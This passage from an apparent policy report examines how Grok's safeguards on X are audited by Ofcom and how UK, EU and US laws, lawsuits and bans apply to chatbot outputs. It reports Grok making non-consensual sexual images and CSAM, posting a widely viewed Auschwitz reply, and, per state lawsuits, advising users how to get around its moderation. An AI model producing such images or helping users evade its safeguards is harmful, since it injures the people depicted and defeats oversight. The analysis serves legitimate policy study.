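Outsiders can also open an account and use the product. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, did this with X and with Grok on X in February and March 2026. Its researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). The audit, announced on 17 February (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*), was part of an investigation into X that Ofcom had opened in January, during the image scandal.

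Ofcom had no product to sell, and it was testing the combined system on the service that xAI's cards leave out. However, its notice doesn't include any findings, methods or number of tests, so the public can't yet tell from the audit whether Grok's safeguards work.

Ofcom announced the audit while it was still under way, so X could have tightened Grok's limits for everybody for a few weeks, though it would have had to identify the audit's accounts to treat them differently. Ofcom planned separate compliance checks from the summer of 2026, using accounts that couldn't be traced to it where necessary, which should give more realistic results.

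The wider investigation had found one fault by October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). In certain circumstances, accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom doesn't say whether it found the fault through its test accounts or X's records. The investigation remained open, with a further update due by the end of the year.

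The public may learn more from another Ofcom project. In its *Transparency notice* (2026) of 22 June, Ofcom said it would test chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie. Researchers planned to create accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and for adults, and to record the sign-up process, the replies and any safety features. If they send the same requests from both kinds of account, they can see whether the chatbots treat teenagers differently. Ofcom expects to publish the results shortly after the end of 2026.

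Test accounts also have limits. A new account lacks the months of conversation that may weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Tests are usually small, and even 100 attempts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. In many countries, testers who got a chatbot to produce CSAM could be committing a crime, so outsiders can't directly test the most important safeguard.

### Public samples, user reports and incident databases

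A random sample of public posts comes closest to showing what people see. The Center for Countering Digital Hate needed only 20,000 images to find a widespread failure, but rarer failures are harder to measure. If 0.1% of Grok's replies were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 harmful replies, though chance alone could make the count anything from 4 to 17. A sample of that size could rule out a rate of 1%, but it could not reliably detect a one-third drop in the rate.

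Counting every reply equally can also mislead. The November 2025 reply about Auschwitz got a million views, about 6,800 times the average of 147 in Mei and colleagues' sample. Researchers should therefore estimate the share of views that went to harmful replies, as well as the share of replies that were harmful.

Getting a random sample has become difficult. X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Researchers also need data from before a change, which Fontana and colleagues lacked when they studied Grok's images after the January restrictions.

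User reports can alert a platform to abuse that its filters miss, but the number of reports is a poor measure of harm. It can rise because a chatbot got worse, because the reporting button became easier to find, or because a campaign encouraged people to use it.

Some organisations told Ofcom (2026) that they had reported suspected hate and terrorism posts to X without learning whether X had received their reports. In May 2026, X promised to review such reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. X also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

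According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X's first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content. Speed is easy to measure, but a company can improve it by making hasty decisions. The targets are also slow compared with how quickly a public reply can spread, since the Auschwitz reply reached a million views in about two days.

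Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect failures, mostly from news reports. They are skewed towards public, shocking cases involving famous companies, so Grok's posts on X are far more likely to appear than a teenager's private chat. They can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many answers went unreported. They are most useful as a source of test cases. Before each update, a developer could check that the new version doesn't repeat any recorded failure, including those of other companies' chatbots.

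### What platforms should publish

Even with good access to public posts, outsiders can't see how many harmful requests people sent in private, how many the model refused, or how many the filters blocked. They usually don't know the filters' thresholds or when the company changed them. Without this information, they can find failures but can't tell how common they are or which safeguard needs fixing.

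Regulators can demand some of this. In February 2026, Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to report how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies argued in court that the demands were disproportionate. X said complying would cost it millions of pounds and called its notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator". The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that the High Court dismissed their case on 30 October. A shorter list of figures about the chatbot alone should cost much less to produce, and the public would benefit more if platforms published the figures than if only a regulator saw them.

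At a minimum, a platform with a chatbot should publish these figures every few months:

- the share of answers that people judged harmful in a random sample, with the sample size, and with public replies, private chats and images counted separately;
- the share of harmless requests that the system refused or blocked, by subject and language, and whether the model or a filter was responsible;
- how many people saw harmful public replies before the platform removed them, and how long removal took;
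- how many complaints users made about the chatbot, and how many the platform upheld;
- the results of system tests on each service after every major change, with the number of tests and how often human graders agreed with the AI grader.

Some of these figures would make a careful platform look worse than a careless one, because a platform that looks harder finds more harm. An independent auditor could reduce that problem by drawing the samples and checking the grading. For private chats, the auditor could inspect a small random sample with identifying details removed, though some conversations would still reveal who wrote them. The platform should tell users about the reviews and keep the samples small, even if that leaves the estimates for rare harms rough.

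## Which laws apply, and to which safeguard?

Few laws mention output filters or refusal training. Most apply to a post, a platform, a company or a function, and leave the choice of safeguard to the company. The same fake nude can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone made it. If the @grok account posts it in a thread, X must treat it as content on its platform. If a user makes it in the separate Grok app and never shares it, many platform laws don't apply, although the user may have committed a crime.

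| What the law covers | Examples | Safeguards it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Content on a platform | UK Online Safety Act, US Take It Down Act | Filters before posting, user reports, removal |
| The platform's assessment of risk | EU Digital Services Act | The combined system, ideally before launch |
| The model's maker | EU AI Act, US lawsuits | Training, system prompts, testing |
| A banned function | EU and Minnesota bans on undressing tools | The image generator and its filters |

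### Content on the platform

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained when a chatbot falls completely outside the Act. Its users must be able to interact only with the chatbot, and it must not search multiple websites or databases or be able to generate pornography.

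The UK Online Safety Act clearly covers X because its users share posts. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) that AI-made material counts as user-generated content when users share it. X therefore had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from seeing it, and remove it swiftly once X knew about it. Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

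Ofcom could not investigate xAI for the illegal images that people made with the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties don't apply when a chatbot creates an image without searching the internet and users can't share it with each other on the service. The Act covers such an image only if it is pornographic, and then the provider must keep children from seeing it. So the Act could require xAI to check a user's age before showing legal pornography, but could not require it to stop an adult from making a fake nude of a colleague in private. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

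The law restricts the user more than it restricts the company. In the UK, it was already a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, whether or not AI made it, or to share an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one.

Ministers also planned to criminalise the supply of "nudification" tools, which alter pictures of people to make them look naked. In February the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. That extension would matter more for private chats than the new offences do, because the police can rarely find out what someone asked in one, while a regulator could ask the company how its filters work.

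On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the X case to illegal content and the related reporting duties. It dropped its assessment of X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful material (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom, 2026). By then X had fixed the fault in its age gates, and Ofcom wanted to finish sooner. The decision seems sensible because the remaining case still covers non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside and can return to them.

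Nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned tech firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

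The US has a narrower federal law about content, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, including a realistic AI-made one. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

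The Act doesn't require a platform to prevent the image, only to remove it within 48 hours, which is a long time for a public reply to stay up. Its definition covers nudity and sexual acts, but many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, so X could have left those up without breaking this law.

### The platform's assessment of risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for "systemic risks" in their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or basic rights. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit every year.

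This duty suits chatbots better than a takedown rule because it applies before anyone is hurt and covers the model, its instructions, its filters and the posting rules together. But it depends on the platform admitting that the chatbot is part of its service. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had produced and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

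Reports written before December 2025 could not have covered the one-click image editor, but they could have covered Grok itself, which had been on X since 2023 and was digitally undressing women there by May 2025. Vergnolle's argument that X should have assessed Grok is convincing, although the full study is still forthcoming. Grok posts in X's threads from an X account, so it is hard to describe it as a separate service.

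The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on 26 January 2026, and it was still open on 3 December. That day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened 31 months earlier, in April 2024. It faulted both Meta's analysis of the risk and its efforts to reduce that risk (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond before any final decision. If the Grok investigation moves at the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings in August 2028.

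The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has already fined X under the same Act for other violations, and in July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That plan appears to concern the earlier violations, not Grok.

### The model's maker

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that make general-purpose models, including the models behind Grok and Meta AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that make the most capable models must also test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

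These powers come closest to regulating refusal training, but they mainly target much bigger dangers. The voluntary code that explains the duties concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so a company could do well on all four and still release a model that writes racist jokes. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

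British data protection law can also apply to a model's maker. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI in February 2026. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data. A photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data even if nobody posts the edited version, so the investigation can cover the private images that Ofcom could not pursue.

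In the US, Virginia and Oregon based their November lawsuits against SpaceX and its subsidiaries on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies failed to build safeguards and misled the public. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the state says the companies falsely claimed to have "implemented and enforced safeguards", and that X's January announcements about blocking edits of real people were misleading because the separate app and website could still make such images.

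The deception claims look easier to prove because a court can compare X's announcement with what Grok still did that week. To find a safeguard inadequate, a court must first decide what would have been adequate. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both states also want court orders to stop the practices and make the companies give up illegal profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and advises users on how to get around its moderation.

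People shown in the images have sued too. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into CSAM (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). A group of women filed a proposed class action in California over sexual deepfakes, and a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

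Another proposed class action alleges that xAI recycles abusive images as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, adding an output filter would not be enough, and xAI would have to retrain the model.

Terms of service can make it harder for users to sue. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over Grok deepfakes of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms required her to sue there, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Victims who have never opened an account have not agreed to those terms.

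### Does Section 230 protect a platform's own chatbot?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason people rarely win lawsuits against platforms over users' posts. It prohibits treating a service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Reason). If a stranger on X falsely writes that a woman robbed a charity, she can sue the stranger but usually not X.

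If Grok repeats the accusation in its own words, the company could use Section 230 only by arguing that somebody else provided the sentence. It could point to the user who asked or to the posts and websites Grok drew on. But the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and a company whose model composes a new sentence seems to meet that test easily. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't protect AI chatbots.

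No court has explicitly extended Section 230 immunity to generative AI, according to an undated article in the Daily Journal. Character.AI did not use it as a defense in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, a lawyer told Fortune (2025). The company argued that chatbot output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded at an early stage, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported.

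In March 2026, the same judge issued two rulings on Meta's advertising tools on the same day and reached different conclusions about Section 230. According to the law firm Finnegan, the judge let scam victims proceed with one case, *Bouck*, in which they alleged that Meta had helped fraudsters create their advertisements. The ruling accepted the victims' allegations as true for the time being and doesn't bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out.

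The immunity may apply differently to filters and chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* advises companies that they may be protected when they use generative AI to moderate content, but may not be when they use it to enhance or revise content. Under that distinction, X would have a fairly strong claim to immunity when a guard model removes a user's post and a weak one when Grok writes a reply or edits a photograph.

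X both hosts content and answers questions, which complicates such cases. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) examines this problem. If Grok wrongly confirms a fake video, X could be immune for the video but liable for the confirmation. X might also argue that xAI was the "other" provider, but that would be difficult because the two companies have the same owner.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a lower court's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity on some claims (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A platform that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case will now usually have to exchange evidence with the other side, which makes the loss more expensive and may bring out internal documents about safeguards.

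### Companion chatbots

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It would probably cover Grok's companion characters and those on Character.AI, but not an @grok reply about a football score.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also have a published procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law,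 in force since November 2025, also requires a response to suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

The suicide procedure is the most useful of these rules because it applies to every user. The rules on sexual content protect only users whom the operator knows to be minors, which gives operators some reason not to find out users' ages. A reminder every three hours costs operators little and does no harm, but it is weaker than forbidding a chatbot to claim to be human.

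### Banned functions and blocked services

The EU AI Act's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban is easy to apply to an app that only undresses people, but harder to apply to a general image tool like Grok Imagine, which also has harmless uses. Regulators have to judge how well such a tool prevents undressing, so in practice the ban requires good safeguards. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

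Minnesota has tried the same approach. Its law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photograph did not, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. Only one legislator voted against the law, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

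xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited too long. He left the free-speech questions for later, calling them "complex" in a ruling described in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He also defended the choice to regulate the tool, because the state had concluded that pursuing users after images had circulated was "not enough", as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes.

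On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how the court will eventually decide.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok itself in January 2026 and lifted the blocks within about a month, after X promised better safeguards. A block puts pressure on a company within days, faster than any other measure discussed here. But it also cuts off people who use the chatbot for harmless purposes such as homework, and people can get around it with a VPN.

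In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the public. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These targets are an unusually clear way to regulate refusal training, but the questions to refuse include political ones, so political censorship helps a model meet the standard.

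### What behaviour does each kind of law reward?

| Option | What it encourages | What it may also encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown duty | Fast removal after a report | Waiting for reports, or removing anything that somebody reports |
| Required safeguards | Filters and tests before launch | A cheap filter that satisfies the wording of the law |
| Audits | Finding faults before the auditor does | Tuning the product to the audit |
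| Disclosure | Good records and promises the company can defend | Looking for less harm, or promising less |
| Ban on a function | Removing the function | Blocking harmless uses, or withdrawing from one state |
| Liability | Preventing harm that victims can prove | Refusing doubtful requests, or settling cases quietly |

The size of a penalty can matter as much as the type of law. Suppose a company's image filter lets through one in 1,000 attempts to undress somebody in a photo, and users in Minnesota make a million attempts. The 1,000 images that get through could cost the company up to $500 million. At Virginia's rate of $2,500 an image, they would cost $2.5 million, and only if the violations were wilful.

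xAI argued that the Minnesota law imposes strict liability, meaning that a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, and has no safe harbour, meaning an exemption for companies with good safeguards. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that it had "no practical choice" but to restrict image editing, although Techdirt could find no announcement that xAI had done so. If a better filter can't bring the risk down to something a company can afford, the sensible response is to switch off the feature in that state. That is an acceptable result for undressing tools, but a bad one for photo editors in general. Under a law with a safe harbour, the company would have more reason to keep improving the filter.

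Liability works best when a victim can show what happened, as the women in the Grok cases can with the pictures. But the subject of a false rumour may never learn which of Grok's replies spread it, and a child who has been talking to a chatbot for months may not know that anything is wrong. Audits and test accounts are better suited to those harms because they don't depend on a victim coming forward.

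Disclosure laws burden companies the least, but xAI has also challenged one in court. According to American Bazaar, a federal judge refused in early 2026 to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. If a company can be punished for a false claim about its safeguards but has no duty to publish anything, its lawyers will advise it to publish as little as possible.

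For images of real people, the best combination is probably a duty to install safeguards before launch, an outside audit, and a takedown rule for whatever gets through. For insults and false claims, where people disagree about what is harmful, governments should mostly limit themselves to requiring disclosure and let the platforms set the thresholds.

### Censorship, vague standards and weak enforcement

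Free-speech groups have objected to Minnesota's law, including some that have no sympathy for undressing tools. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version but opposed the final one. According to Techdirt, the law isn't limited to images made without consent and could cover someone who edits a photograph of themselves. The legislature could fix that by adding consent to the definition, and Techdirt points out that Minnesota's Supreme Court explained how to write such a law when it upheld the state's ban on sharing intimate images.

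The censorship objection is much harder to answer when a law covers opinions. A rule that a chatbot must avoid "harmful" political content would give officials the same power that China's government has, and a nervous company would make its chatbot refuse even more than the rule required. The Digital Services Act lowers that danger by regulating how platforms deal with risks instead of listing forbidden opinions. But those risks include effects on elections and public debate, so the Commission's demands in those areas deserve closer scrutiny than its demands about CSAM.

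Companies also complain that words such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" don't tell them how good a filter has to be. That is a fair complaint, but if regulators set exact numbers, a developer can tune a model to a fixed set of test questions, and a number that is strict for one harm can make no sense for another. Regulators could keep the flexible wording and publish examples of what they would accept, such as a check that compares the original photograph with the edited one. Simmons & Simmons says Ofcom will expect guardrails on both prompts and outputs, limits on manipulating real people's images, and testing before deployment.

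Weak enforcement is the most serious of these objections. X left Grok out of three risk reports, and the only known consequence so far is an investigation. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't act effectively on CSAM, where the law is clearest, it has little hope of doing so on disinformation or addictive design. The US government is also pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement.

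Investigations can still change a company's behaviour before they end. X announced its January block on editing images of real people nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, and it fixed its age gates as soon as Ofcom raised the fault. The block can't be credited to Ofcom alone, because Indonesia, Malaysia, several other governments and many angry users were also pressing X at the time. It also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where Ofcom had no power to make xAI apply it.
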